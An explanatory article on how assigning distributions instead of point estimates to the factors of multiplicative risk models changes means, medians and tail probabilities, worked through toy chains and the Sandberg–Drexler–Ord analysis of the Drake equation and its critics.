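# Parameter uncertainty in multiplicative risk models, from the Drake equation to AI catastrophe arguments

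## What happens when uncertain factors are multiplied

A multiplicative risk model estimates a quantity by splitting it into factors and multiplying them. The Drake equation does this for the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. Reactor safety studies do it for the frequency of serious accidents, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did it for the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity. In one kind of multiplicative model, the conjunctive chain, the outcome happens only if every step in a sequence happens. Each factor is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps happened, and the product is the probability of the outcome.

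People rarely know the factors well, but they usually write down a single number for each, called a point estimate, and multiply these numbers as if they were exact. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) object that people who do this implicitly claim complete certainty about every factor, even when they admit that some of their numbers are guesses.

The alternative is to give each factor a probability distribution, which weights its possible values, and calculate the distribution of their product. This accounts for parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in the model, but not for structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the model's form. For example, the chain might have the wrong steps, or the outcome could come about by another route.

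Replacing point estimates with probability distributions can change a multiplicative model's result by orders of magnitude, or not at all.

### A chain of six steps

Suppose an outcome needs six steps. As far as anyone knows, each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and learning which value holds at one step gives no information about the others. The average at each step is 0.5, so someone using point estimates would put the outcome's probability at 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

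Someone working with distributions has to consider 64 equally likely combinations. The product depends only on how many steps are at 0.9, so the combinations can be grouped into seven rows.

| Steps at 0.9 | Combinations (of 64) | Product | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 6 | 5.9% | 35% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% | 10% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.073% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.0081% | 0.1% |
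| 1 | 6 | 0.0009% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | under 0.1% |

The mean is the sum of each possible product times its share of the combinations. It comes to 1.6%, the same as the point-estimate answer. The median is the value that the result is equally likely to fall above or below. When the 64 products are sorted, the middle falls among the twenty combinations with three high steps, so the median is 0.073%. The mean is 21 times as large, and only 7 of the 64 combinations exceed it.

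To find the geometric mean, we average the logarithms of the values and convert back. For two equally likely values this is the square root of their product, so a single step has a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and the chain has a geometric mean of 0.3⁶, or 0.073%. This equals the median because the logarithm of the result is spread symmetrically around its middle, but in general the two can differ.

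A fourth summary, the geometric mean of odds, is common in work that combines forecasts. This method converts each probability p to odds, p/(1−p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. It is attractive because it treats an event and its opposite alike. If the estimates for a single step are 0.9 and 0.1, the plain geometric mean gives the step a 0.3 chance of happening and a 0.3 chance of failing, which do not add up to 1. The corresponding odds are 9 and 1/9, whose geometric mean is 1, so each outcome has a probability of 0.5.

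With the same inputs, the geometric mean of odds gives different answers depending on whether it is taken before or after multiplying. Taking it at each step and then multiplying gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Multiplying first and then taking it over the 64 products gives 0.074%, which is lower by a factor of 21. This second result is close to the plain geometric mean because odds and probabilities are nearly the same when both are small.

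A longer chain, or one whose factors can take any value in a range, has too many combinations to list, so Monte Carlo simulation samples them. A computer draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values, and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times, until the results appear in roughly the right proportions. The number of runs needed depends on the summary being estimated. More than half of the six-step mean comes from just one of the 64 combinations, and a simulation of 100 runs has about a one-in-five chance of never drawing it. If that happens, the simulation will tend to give a mean of around 0.7%, less than half the true figure. With 10,000 runs, the typical error falls to about 0.07 percentage points.

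### Why most runs come out low and the mean stays put

High and low draws cancel in a sum, but not in a product of probabilities, because no factor can exceed 1. Compared with a draw at the average of 0.5, a draw of 0.1 cuts the product to a fifth, while a draw of 0.9 raises it by a factor of only 1.8, and even a draw of 1 would only double it. It therefore takes three draws of 0.9 to make up for one of 0.1, although the two values are equally likely. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor, so a single low draw limits the result however high the others are.

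From here it is a small step to the conclusion that uncertainty has lowered the risk. If "the risk" means the mean, it has not. Take two independent factors X and Y, and write E[X] for the mean of X. Independence means that the probability of any pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities, so

$$E[XY]=\sum_x\sum_y xy\,P(X=x)\,P(Y=y)=\Big(\sum_x x\,P(X=x)\Big)\Big(\sum_y y\,P(Y=y)\Big)=E[X]\,E[Y]$$

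The product XY is independent of a third factor, so the same step can be applied again to multiply them. The argument extends to any number of independent factors, and for continuous distributions the sums become integrals. The result doesn't depend on the spread of the factors, so the product of any six independent probabilities that each average 0.5 has a mean of 1.6%, whether their distributions are narrow or as wide as probabilities allow.

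So the cap at 1 lowers the product in a typical run, but the rare runs in which nearly every step is high restore the average exactly. The table shows both effects as the two values move further apart while their average stays at 0.5. The last column covers a different case, in which all six steps are high or low together.

| Possible values at each step | Mean, independent steps | Median, independent steps | Mean, steps moving together |
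|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 1.6% | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 1.6% | 0.41% | 13.1% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.073% | 26.6% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 1.6% | 0.0001% | 47.1% |

If d is the distance of each value from 0.5, a high step and a low step multiply to (0.5 + d)(0.5 − d) = 0.25 − d². The median is the product of three such pairs, (0.25 − d²)³, which shrinks as d grows. Spreading a factor out around a fixed mean always lowers the geometric mean, whatever the distribution. The median can move either way in a short chain with lopsided distributions, but with several independent factors it usually falls too.

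### When the steps rise and fall together

Everything so far assumes that the uncertainties about the probabilities of different steps are independent. The steps themselves may depend on one another, since each probability in a conjunctive chain is already conditional on the earlier steps. The proof fails if learning that step two is more likely than expected would also raise one's estimate for step five.

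The correction term is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities stray from their means in the same direction at the same time. By definition, Cov(X,Y) is the mean of (X − E[X])(Y − E[Y]). Multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives

$$E[XY]=E[X]\,E[Y]+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

Suppose two steps are equally likely to be both 0.9 or both 0.1. Each differs from its mean of 0.5 by 0.4, always in the same direction as the other, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the mean of the product is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.41. Averaging the two possible products, 0.81 and 0.01, also gives 0.41. If the steps always took opposite values, the covariance would be −0.16 and the product would always be 0.09.

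If all six steps are perfectly correlated, their probabilities are either all 0.9 or all 0.1, with equal chance. This could happen because one fact about the world affects every step, or because a forecaster is generally optimistic or gloomy. The product is then either 0.9⁶ (53%) or 0.1⁶ (one in a million). Its mean is 26.6%, 17 times the mean for independent steps, even though the distribution of each step is the same.

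The geometric mean stays the same whether or not the steps are related. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the parts are related, so the geometric mean is still 0.3⁶, or 0.073%. An analyst can therefore compute it correctly without knowing how the steps are related. But it doesn't distinguish between a risk scattered across 64 possibilities and an even chance of a 53% risk, which are very different situations.

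### The lognormal case

When uncertainty spans orders of magnitude, analysts often use the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. This choice makes sense because products of many independent positive factors tend towards the lognormal under fairly mild conditions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards the normal distribution.

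If the natural logarithm of a quantity has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

$$\text{median}=e^{\mu},\qquad \text{mean}=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

and the geometric mean equals the median. The mean is larger by a factor of e^(σ²/2). A lognormal quantity is as likely to be at least ten times its median as to be a tenth of it or less, but a value ten times the median lies nine medians above it, while a value of a tenth lies only 0.9 of a median below. The large values pull harder on the average.

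When independent lognormal factors multiply, their μ's and σ²'s add. For n factors with the same σ, the mean of the product is therefore e^(nσ²/2) times the median. Engineers often state the width of a lognormal as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. With an error factor of 3, the mean of one factor is 1.25 times its median, and the mean of a product of six is 3.8 times its median. With an error factor of 9, the ratio is 2.4 for one factor and 211 for six. Large gaps also appear in applied models. In one simulation of the Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues got a mean of 53 million civilizations and a median of 100.

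Probabilities fit the lognormal only roughly because they cannot exceed 1, while the lognormal has no upper limit. In the six-step chain, the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of 1.1, so the formula predicts a gap of 37. The true gap is 21 because the factors stop at 0.9 and have no long upper tail. The approximation is safer for small probabilities and for quantities that can exceed 1, such as failure rates.

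The formulas also show why it matters whether a point estimate is a mean or a median. Someone who reports "50" may intend either, and the difference matters once somebody else adds a spread. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by the spacecraft reliability engineers Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, gives the example of a component with a reported rate of 50 failures per million hours. If 50 is the mean, widening the error factor from 3 to 9 lowers the median from 40.0 to 20.5, but if 50 is the median, the same change raises the mean from 62 to 122. Added uncertainty can therefore make the component look safer or more dangerous depending on how the 50 is interpreted, even though the engineer knows the same amount about the component in both cases.

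Britton and colleagues worry most about the first habit. Analysts in their field typically take the reported figure as the mean and widen the spread around it, often without much rationale. The resulting distribution puts more weight on low failure rates than the experts who supplied the figure may have intended. Britton and colleagues advise treating the figure as the median and showing the experts a plot of the resulting curve before anyone uses it.

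### Jensen's inequality

Most of these gaps follow from a theorem that the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. If a function's graph curves upward, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average input. The inequality reverses if the graph curves downward. For example, the graph of the squaring function curves upward. If a quantity is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the average of its square is 0.41, while the square of its average is 0.25.

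This is the earlier case of two steps that move together. Six steps that move together amount to the sixth power of one uncertain number, which curves upward more steeply than the square, so the result is 26.6% rather than 1.6%. The logarithm curves downward, which is why a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean. The theorem doesn't create a gap for a product of independent factors, because the product is a straight line in each factor when the others are held fixed, so the spread in each factor doesn't change the product's mean.

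Curvature can matter again, though, when the product is an input to another calculation. *Using Stochastic Data Systems* (2026), a magazine article from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes a million-dollar penalty that applies only when an outcome crosses a threshold. The average outcome is well below the threshold, so the penalty at the average is zero. But 15% of outcomes cross it, so the average penalty is $150,000. A function with a jump like this curves neither upward nor downward throughout, so Jensen's inequality does not determine the direction of the error. If the average outcome had been above the threshold, the penalty at the average would have been too high.

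The same INFORMS article gives an example in which each drone in a swarm must get through five uncertain stages, from deployment to finding its target. If the probability at every stage is known, the mission has a 90% chance of success. If the probabilities are given distributions instead, the chance drops to 76%. The product-of-means rule still applies to a single drone, whose chance of success would not change if the probabilities varied independently around the same means. The mission's chance probably drops because it depends on how many drones get through, and they all face the same unknown probabilities, so if those are low, they are low for every drone at once. A planner can recover some of the lost chance by sending more drones, or by running more tests beforehand to narrow the distributions.

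## The Drake equation with distributions instead of single numbers

The Drake equation dates from 1961. That year, as the textbook chapter *The Drake Equation and the Fermi Paradox* recounts, Green Bank Observatory in West Virginia hosted a conference on whether searches for extraterrestrial intelligence had any chance of detecting something. The astronomer Frank Drake proposed a way to estimate how many civilizations there might be to find:

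$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

N is the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that astronomers on Earth could detect. The seven factors are:

- R*, the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year
- f_p, the fraction of stars that have planets
- n_e, the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets
- f_l, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins
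- f_i, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves
- f_c, the fraction of intelligent civilizations that become detectable
- L, the number of years for which a civilization stays detectable

The first six factors multiply to give the number of new detectable civilizations per year. Multiplying by L gives N, the number present at any one time, just as a university's yearly intake times the length of its course gives its enrolment. Astronomers can measure R* and f_p, but we know of life and intelligence only on Earth, so the later factors are largely guesses. Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011) show how much these guesses affect N in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*. With Drake's values from 1961, a new civilization appears every 1,000 years, so N is 10 if civilizations last 10,000 years and 0.2 if they last 200. With more recent values, one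 appears every 14 years, and the same two lifetimes give an N of 700 and 14.

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between large values of N and a sky that looks empty. At Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, and by most estimates settling all of it would take around ten million years, a small fraction of its age. If civilizations are at all common, humans should have noticed one by now. People have suggested that other civilizations are hiding, or that they destroy themselves before they can travel or communicate. Sandberg and colleagues object that any such mechanism would have to work almost without exception. If 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, a galaxy that would otherwise hold 10,000 would still hold 100.

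*A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021) treats N as an average, the mean of a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they happen independently at a steady rate. The chance of an empty galaxy is then e^(−N). If N is 1, the chance is 37%. If N is 100, it is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so anyone who takes an estimate that high at face value has to find the silence astonishing. Among the published estimates that Sandberg and colleagues collected, 64% are above 100.

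### Nine uncertain factors and 100 billion stars

Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show the problem with point estimates. Nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilization arises at a star, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, independently of the others. Someone using point estimates would set every factor to its average, 0.1. The product is then one in a billion, so the expected number of civilizations is 100 and the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

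When Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random in a Monte Carlo simulation, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of runs. The probability of an empty galaxy calculated from point estimates was too low by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

Because the factors are independent, N still averages 100, but a typical draw is much lower. A factor spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 has a geometric mean of 0.2/e, or 0.074, about a quarter below its mean of 0.1. Over nine factors these shortfalls compound, so the geometric mean of N is only 6.3. The median is a little higher, at about 9. In about 18% of draws N exceeds its mean, and in about 25% it is below 1.

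The overall chance of an empty galaxy is the average of e^(−N) across all the draws. A draw with N = 0.1 gives a 90% chance, while a draw with N = 1,000 gives practically none. Nearly all of the 21% therefore comes from the low draws, and raising N further in the high draws would barely change it. Because e^(−N) is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that spreading N out around a fixed mean raises the chance of an empty galaxy.

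The blogger Scott Alexander, in *SSC Journal Club*, gives a version with a single factor. God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if tails. The average is five billion, but anyone who knew about the coin and saw no aliens would simply conclude that it had landed tails.

### Earlier work with distributions

Sandberg and colleagues cite several researchers who had gone beyond single numbers before 2018. In *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, Forgan (2008) simulated the galaxy, sampling each star's mass, age and any planets to match astronomical data. Life on suitable planets could then pass through about six evolutionary stages, with occasional mass extinctions. He ran 100 simulated galaxies under each of three hypotheses. An average of 361 advanced civilizations arose over the galaxy's lifetime if life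 needed strict conditions to begin, compared with 37,965 if life could spread between neighbouring planets.

The small standard deviations, 2 and 20, measure only how much luck varies from one simulated galaxy to the next, because Forgan held the biology nearly fixed. Under the first hypothesis, for instance, life was certain to begin on any planet that met the conditions. He warned readers that the results were precise but not necessarily accurate, a case of "garbage in, garbage out". The hundredfold gap between his hypotheses is a better guide to the real uncertainty than the spread within either of them.

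Glade and colleagues also modelled chance variation by treating the appearance of civilizations as a random process in time. They derived a standard error for N, which is about 3 when N is 10. They took the values of the factors as given, so their calculation doesn't account for the possibility that f_l is wrong by a factor of a trillion.

In *The Statistical Drake Equation* (2008), the mathematician Claudio Maccone replaced the seven numbers with seven random variables and argued that N must be approximately lognormal. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Introduction to the Statistical Drake Equation* (2010), which reprints that paper, includes an example in which the seven point estimates multiply to 3,500 civilizations. With a uniform distribution around each estimate, the fitted lognormal has a median of 1,740, a mean of 4,590 and a standard deviation of 11,195. The report calls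 the mean the "really important value" and concludes that the statistical version raises hopes of finding another civilization.

Each distribution is centred on the original point estimate, so if the factors are independent, the exact mean is still 3,500. The extra thousand or so comes from the lognormal approximation, which has a longer upper tail than a product of seven bounded factors. The example also makes an empty galaxy unlikely, since N falls below 1 in only about 0.04% of draws. Its inputs imply that life begins on between 33% and 67% of suitable planets, and distributions this narrow do little to resolve the Fermi paradox. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the earlier papers were meant to make the Drake equation more precise and did not apply their results to the paradox.

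### Resampling the literature

Sandberg and colleagues set the width of the distributions in two ways. The first was to use the disagreement among published estimates as a proxy for uncertainty. The literature contains dozens of estimates of N, from 0.0003 to 100 million, and most authors also gave values for the separate factors. A computer picks one published value at random for each factor, possibly from seven different authors, and multiplies them to produce a synthetic estimate of N.

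Many repetitions of this produced the mean of 53 million and the median of 100 mentioned earlier. Most of the synthetic estimates of N are above 1, but the low values extend over more than 30 orders of magnitude. In 30% of the estimates, N is below 1, which Sandberg and colleagues treat as our being alone in the galaxy. (Averaging e^(−N) would be more exact, but they found that it changed the answer by only about 1%.) In 10%, N is below 10⁻¹⁰, so low that the expected number of civilizations in the whole observable universe is below one. To check how much a few extreme papers might affect these percentages, they resampled the set of estimates and got ranges of 27% to 52% for N below 1 and 0.2% to 20% for N below 10⁻¹⁰.

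The tail is much longer than the range of published values of N because random mixing can combine low values that no single author may have combined. For example, if one author thinks life is very rare and another thinks intelligence is very rare, a synthetic estimate can include both low values.

Mixing estimates from different authors can also combine inconsistent definitions. Sandberg and colleagues remark that much of the disagreement about n_e concerns which requirements belong in n_e and which belong in f_l. Suppose one author counts a stable climate as part of being habitable, and another counts it as a condition for life to begin. A synthetic estimate that takes n_e from the first and f_l from the second counts the climate requirement twice, while the reverse choice omits it. Some of the spread may therefore come from these inconsistencies, so the 30% is better read as a rough picture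 of opinion in the field than as a measure of any individual researcher's beliefs.

### A rate with a spread of 50 orders of magnitude

In their second analysis, Sandberg and colleagues chose the distributions themselves. They counted almost any rocky planet at a suitable distance from its star as habitable and put the remaining obstacles into the later factors, which avoided the problem of definitions. For six of the seven factors, they used log-uniform distributions, which give equal probability to each order of magnitude in a range. The table adds each distribution's mean and median.

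| Factor | Distribution | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| R*, stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 21.5 | 10 |
| f_p, stars with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.391 | 0.316 |
| n_e, habitable planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.391 | 0.316 |
| f_l, life begins | Calculated from a lognormal rate | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| f_i, intelligence evolves | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 0.145 | 0.0316 |
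| f_c, becomes detectable | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | 0.215 | 0.1 |
| L, years detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion | 543 million | 1 million |

The range for L ends at ten billion years because the galaxy is not old enough for a longer lifetime to increase the number of civilizations around today.

The unusual row is f_l. Instead of guessing a fraction directly, Sandberg and colleagues started from the rate at which life begins. If the right chemical event happens λ times per unit of volume per year, in a volume V of suitable material that lasts t years, a planet can expect λVt such events. The probability of at least one is

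$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

They then considered how uncertain the three quantities are. The time available could span three orders of magnitude, from about ten million years, if life can begin only during some rare geological episode, to ten billion. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, because the chemistry might work throughout deep bodies of water or only in thin films near a heat source where the right molecules are concentrated.

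The rate λ is far more uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues used the rate at which bacteria divide as an upper bound. To get an idea of how low λ could be, they considered how long a protein would take to find its folded shape by trying shapes at random. Even a protein of moderate size would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do, but there was no evolution before life began. The waiting time in a random search grows exponentially with the size of the molecule, so modest differences in the assumed size of the first self-copying system lead to very large differences in the estimated rate.

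Many biologists think that life based on RNA came before the present system of DNA and proteins. Life elsewhere might never make that transition, or it might settle into a genetic system that evolves too slowly to produce anything complex. Sandberg and colleagues define f_l to cover only life that can evolve further, which is partly why they could keep the modest range for f_i found in the literature.

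They settled on an uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude for λVt as a whole, calling this conservative. They represented it with a lognormal distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, a choice that critics dispute. Two standard deviations on either side of the median span the 200 orders of magnitude. They had no good reason to centre the distribution on any particular value, so they chose a median of one event per habitable planet, which made their own case harder to establish.

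The formula turns this single broad distribution of rates into two separate groups of values for f_l. A fraction can't exceed 1, so every rate well above one event per planet gives a fraction close to 1. When the rate is well below one, the fraction nearly equals the rate, so a rate of 10⁻⁴⁰ gives a fraction of about 10⁻⁴⁰. Only about 2% of draws put f_l between 1% and 99%. In most of the others, life is either close to universal or so rare that even the number of stars in the galaxy does little to make it likely.

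With these inputs, the simulation gave N a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. N was below 1 in 52% of draws, and in 38% it was low enough that humanity would be alone in the observable universe.

Readers can check the mean by hand using the table. Multiplying the seven means gives about 28 million, close to the simulated mean, as expected for independent factors. Multiplying the seven medians gives about 2,000. This is a natural point estimate for someone who thinks in typical values, and it would make an empty galaxy almost impossible, but the simulated median is lower by a factor of about 6,000. The difference comes from the split in f_l. N is usually in the hundreds or higher when life is common, and usually negligible when life is rare. The median falls between these two groups, where there are few results, so it represents neither group. N triples between the 50th and 52nd percentiles,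 so a small change in the inputs can move the median a long way.

Uncertainty about the origin-of-life factor can alone produce a substantial probability that humanity is alone. When Sandberg and colleagues fixed the other six factors at the most optimistic values in the literature, N was still below 1 in 41% of draws, and humanity was alone in the observable universe in 32%. Raising the median rate of life's origin by ten orders of magnitude also made little difference, because the distribution's lower tail extends much further than that.

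Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, reran the simulation and got 48% and 26%, where Sandberg and colleagues had 52% and 38%. They attribute the gap to a strikingly flat tail in the original distribution. A likely cause is that the two simulations used different units for the standard deviation of 50. If it is measured in orders of magnitude, the results are about 52% and 39%, close to the original figures. If it is measured in natural logarithms, it equals only about 22 orders of magnitude, and the results are about 48% and 26%.

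### Updating on an empty sky

So far the distribution doesn't account for the fact that nobody has found any aliens. We can use Bayes' rule to include this fact, weighting each draw by the probability that astronomers would have seen nothing if that draw were correct. This shifts weight from draws with many civilizations in the galaxy to draws with few or none. The size of the shift depends on how we model the failure to detect anything, and Sandberg and colleagues tried four models.

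| Evidence | Mean N | Median N | N below 1 | Alone in observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 2.5 million | 0.19 | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 18 parsecs (59 light-years) | 78,000 | 0.0048 | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 19 million | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 66% | 54% |
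| No settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 0.072 | 8.1 × 10⁻³⁵ | 99.6% | 85% |

Finding no civilizations around 1,000 stars is weak evidence in a galaxy of 300 billion. If a million of those stars had civilizations, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them 99.7% of the time. The search would probably find one only if N were in the hundreds of millions. Draws that large are rare, but they supplied most of the mean, so how strong the evidence looks depends on the summary used. The mean falls by a factor of eleven, while the chance that N is below 1 rises by only one percentage point.

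The galaxy survey looked for civilizations that capture most of the starlight in their galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues assumed a 50% chance that such engineering is possible and, if it is, a 1% chance that a given civilization achieves it. Under the first assumption, the survey would have at least a 50% chance of finding none even if the universe were full of civilizations, so finding none can at most double the odds that we are alone.

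The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence because it covers the whole history of the galaxy. A radio search can find only civilizations that are transmitting at the right time, whereas a civilization that began spreading a billion years ago could have filled the galaxy by now. But the argument holds only if settlement is feasible and lasting, and if humans can recognize the results. Sandberg and colleagues allow for a systematic failure of these conditions, and show that it moves the answer back towards the original distribution. If there is an even chance that observers on Earth would have missed any settlers, the 99.6% drops to roughly two-thirds.

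The observation that one civilization exists could count in the opposite direction. Baak and Snoek argue that the Drake equation covers humanity too, so values of N that make humanity's existence wildly improbable should be ruled out. They discard every draw in which the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is below 0.051, the value at which the chance of at least one is 5%. In their rerun, the share of draws with humanity alone in the observable universe falls from 26% to 2.4%, but the share with humanity alone in the galaxy falls only from 48% to 32%.

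The standard reply comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. Anyone who asks the question must already live on a planet with life, so they would see one such planet whether life is common or rare. Baak and Snoek follow the astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire, who holds that the right comparison is how probable life on Earth was before it began, and they accept that this is contested. Their cutoff also depends on the assumption that observers could have arisen only in the observable universe. If the universe is vastly larger, very rare life would still begin somewhere, and its inhabitants would see an empty sky, as humans do. Even with the cutoff, the distribution gives a one-in-three chance of a silent Milky Way, so the silence is not very surprising.

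### Which factor the silence bears on

The absence of any sign of other civilizations is evidence that the product is small, but it does not show which factor makes it small. Some people argue that an obstacle, often called the Great Filter, must stop dead matter from turning into civilizations that fill galaxies. Humanity has already passed the early steps, so they conclude that if the obstacle lies in a late step, such as surviving one's own technology, humanity will probably fail there too.

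An empty galaxy is evidence mainly about the factors uncertain enough to explain it. Suppose N is 1,000 × A × B, where A, the origin of life, is equally likely to be 1 or 10⁻²⁰, and B, survival, is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1. If A is 1, N is either 1,000 or 100, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. If A is 10⁻²⁰, the galaxy is almost certainly empty whatever B is. Someone who learns that the galaxy is empty should therefore become nearly certain that A is tiny but leave B at even odds, because B's range is too narrow to explain the emptiness.

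The full model behaves similarly. Before the update, the simulated median of f_l is 0.64. It falls to 0.09 after the search of 1,000 stars and to 3 × 10⁻³⁸ after the settlement argument. The median of L starts at a million years and never falls below 450,000, and the settlement argument, the strongest of the four, leaves it at a million. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. This does not show that humanity is safe, because L keeps nearly all of its original uncertainty and most of the reasons for worrying about extinction do not depend on aliens.

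The model treats the factors as independent, but Sandberg and colleagues cite work by Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showing that strong enough correlations between them affect the Great Filter argument. They tested two plausible sources of correlation, life spreading from planet to planet and gamma-ray bursts that sterilize whole regions at once, and found modest effects. Swapping the log-uniform distributions for lognormal ones changed nothing. The conclusion does need far more uncertainty about the past steps than about the future ones. It could fail if f_c turned out to be radically uncertain, or if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

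## How much the Drake result depends on the assumed odds of life beginning

The 38% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe comes mostly from the assumed rate at which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues gave this rate a spread of 50 orders of magnitude, far more than they gave any other input. James Fodor, a critic of their paper, reran the simulation and then changed the inputs to see how the result would change.

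| Version | Median N | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |
| Fodor's replication | 2.32 | 47% | 26% |
| Origin of life treated like the other factors | 1 | 50% | 0.004% |
| Log-uniform ranges straight from the literature | near 0 | 96% | 51% |
| Fodor's preferred inputs | 9,950 | 6% | effectively 0% |

Fodor's replication gives lower figures than the original paper, by about as much as Baak and Snoek's does, probably because he too set the spread in natural logarithms instead of orders of magnitude. He also reran the version in which only the origin of life is uncertain and got 28% and 15%, where the paper has 41% and 32%. The same mix-up would explain that gap too.

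### Fodor's three objections

Fodor's first objection is that four of the seven factors are fractions, which cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so almost any new doubt extends the range of results downward. For example, Sandberg and colleagues list alternative genetic systems among their reasons for uncertainty about f_l, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. More ways for life to start should make life more likely, but in the model they justify a wider range for f_l, which raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy. Fodor compares this with an argument for the resurrection of Jesus that multiplies the chances of each disciple hallucinating separately and arrives at less than 10⁻⁴⁰.

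The flaw in the resurrection argument is that it assumes independence, when people who know each other can share a delusion. Multiplication is sound, and the cap at 1 does not lower the mean. Sandberg and colleagues concede that correlated factors can matter, but in their model even a perfect correlation between f_l and f_i, the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence, would only about double the mean of N. It would change the 38% by less than a percentage point, because f_i spans three orders of magnitude and f_l spans far more.

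If life can begin in two ways, the rates add, and life is rare only if both are slow. Under the 2018 prior, the rate has a 42% chance of being below 10⁻¹⁰ per planet. If there are two routes, with rates drawn independently from that prior, the chance that both are that slow is 18%. With five routes, the chance that all five are that slow is 1.3%. The real drop would be smaller, because the routes share some unknowns, such as how large a molecule has to be before it can copy itself.

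Second, Fodor objects that Sandberg and colleagues treated f_l differently from the other factors. The rate formula has a precedent in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011), by the astrophysicists David Spiegel and Edwin Turner, but the width of 50 is based on an analogy with proteins folding at random. Fodor thinks this analogy is a poor guide because early chemistry probably had catalysts that nobody has identified yet.

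When he instead gives f_l a log-uniform range from the literature, leaving out a few outliers, the chance of being alone in the universe falls almost to zero. His results imply a range of about 10⁻⁷ to 1. The smallest possible N is then 10⁻¹², so N falls below 10⁻¹⁰ only if nearly every factor is close to its minimum. The chance of being alone in the galaxy hardly changes.

For his third objection, Fodor looked up the lowest published values of f_l and f_i that Sandberg and colleagues had collected. He could check six of them, and four were wrong. The source for one contained only an illustrative table with a value of 10%. Another number came from Frank Tipler's 1980 argument that alien probes would have reached us by now, so anyone who uses it as a starting estimate and then updates on the silence counts the silence twice. Of the two accurate entries, one was an arbitrary small number and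 the other was the chance of evolving humans in their present form. This is a serious problem for the synthetic estimates, whose long lower tail depends on such values, but much less of a problem for the second model, where the lower tail comes from the chemistry.

### Floors without evidence

Fodor's preferred inputs count habitable moons, which allows up to 100 habitable worlds per star, and put f_l between 1% and 100%. His published mean and median imply that civilizations last between 1,000 and ten billion years. The smallest N these ranges permit is 10⁻⁵, so the 0% in the last row of the table follows from the assumed ranges, and the simulation could not have produced any other figure. Defending that 0% would require evidence that life begins on at least 1% of habitable planets, or at least evidence for some lower limit that is not extremely small, and nobody has such evidence.

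Even if Fodor is right, civilizations are sparse. A median of 9,950 in a galaxy of 300 billion stars is one for every 30 million stars, so a radio search of a few thousand stars would almost certainly find nothing. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) supports this with a simulation of how often Earth would have received a signal since its space age began. Across a wide range of settings with plenty of habitable planets, the median probability is below 0.42. It drops below 0.06 if life usually needs about 4.5 billion years to reach space, as it did here. (Someone who doesn't know which setting is right should use the mean of those probabilities, which could be higher.)

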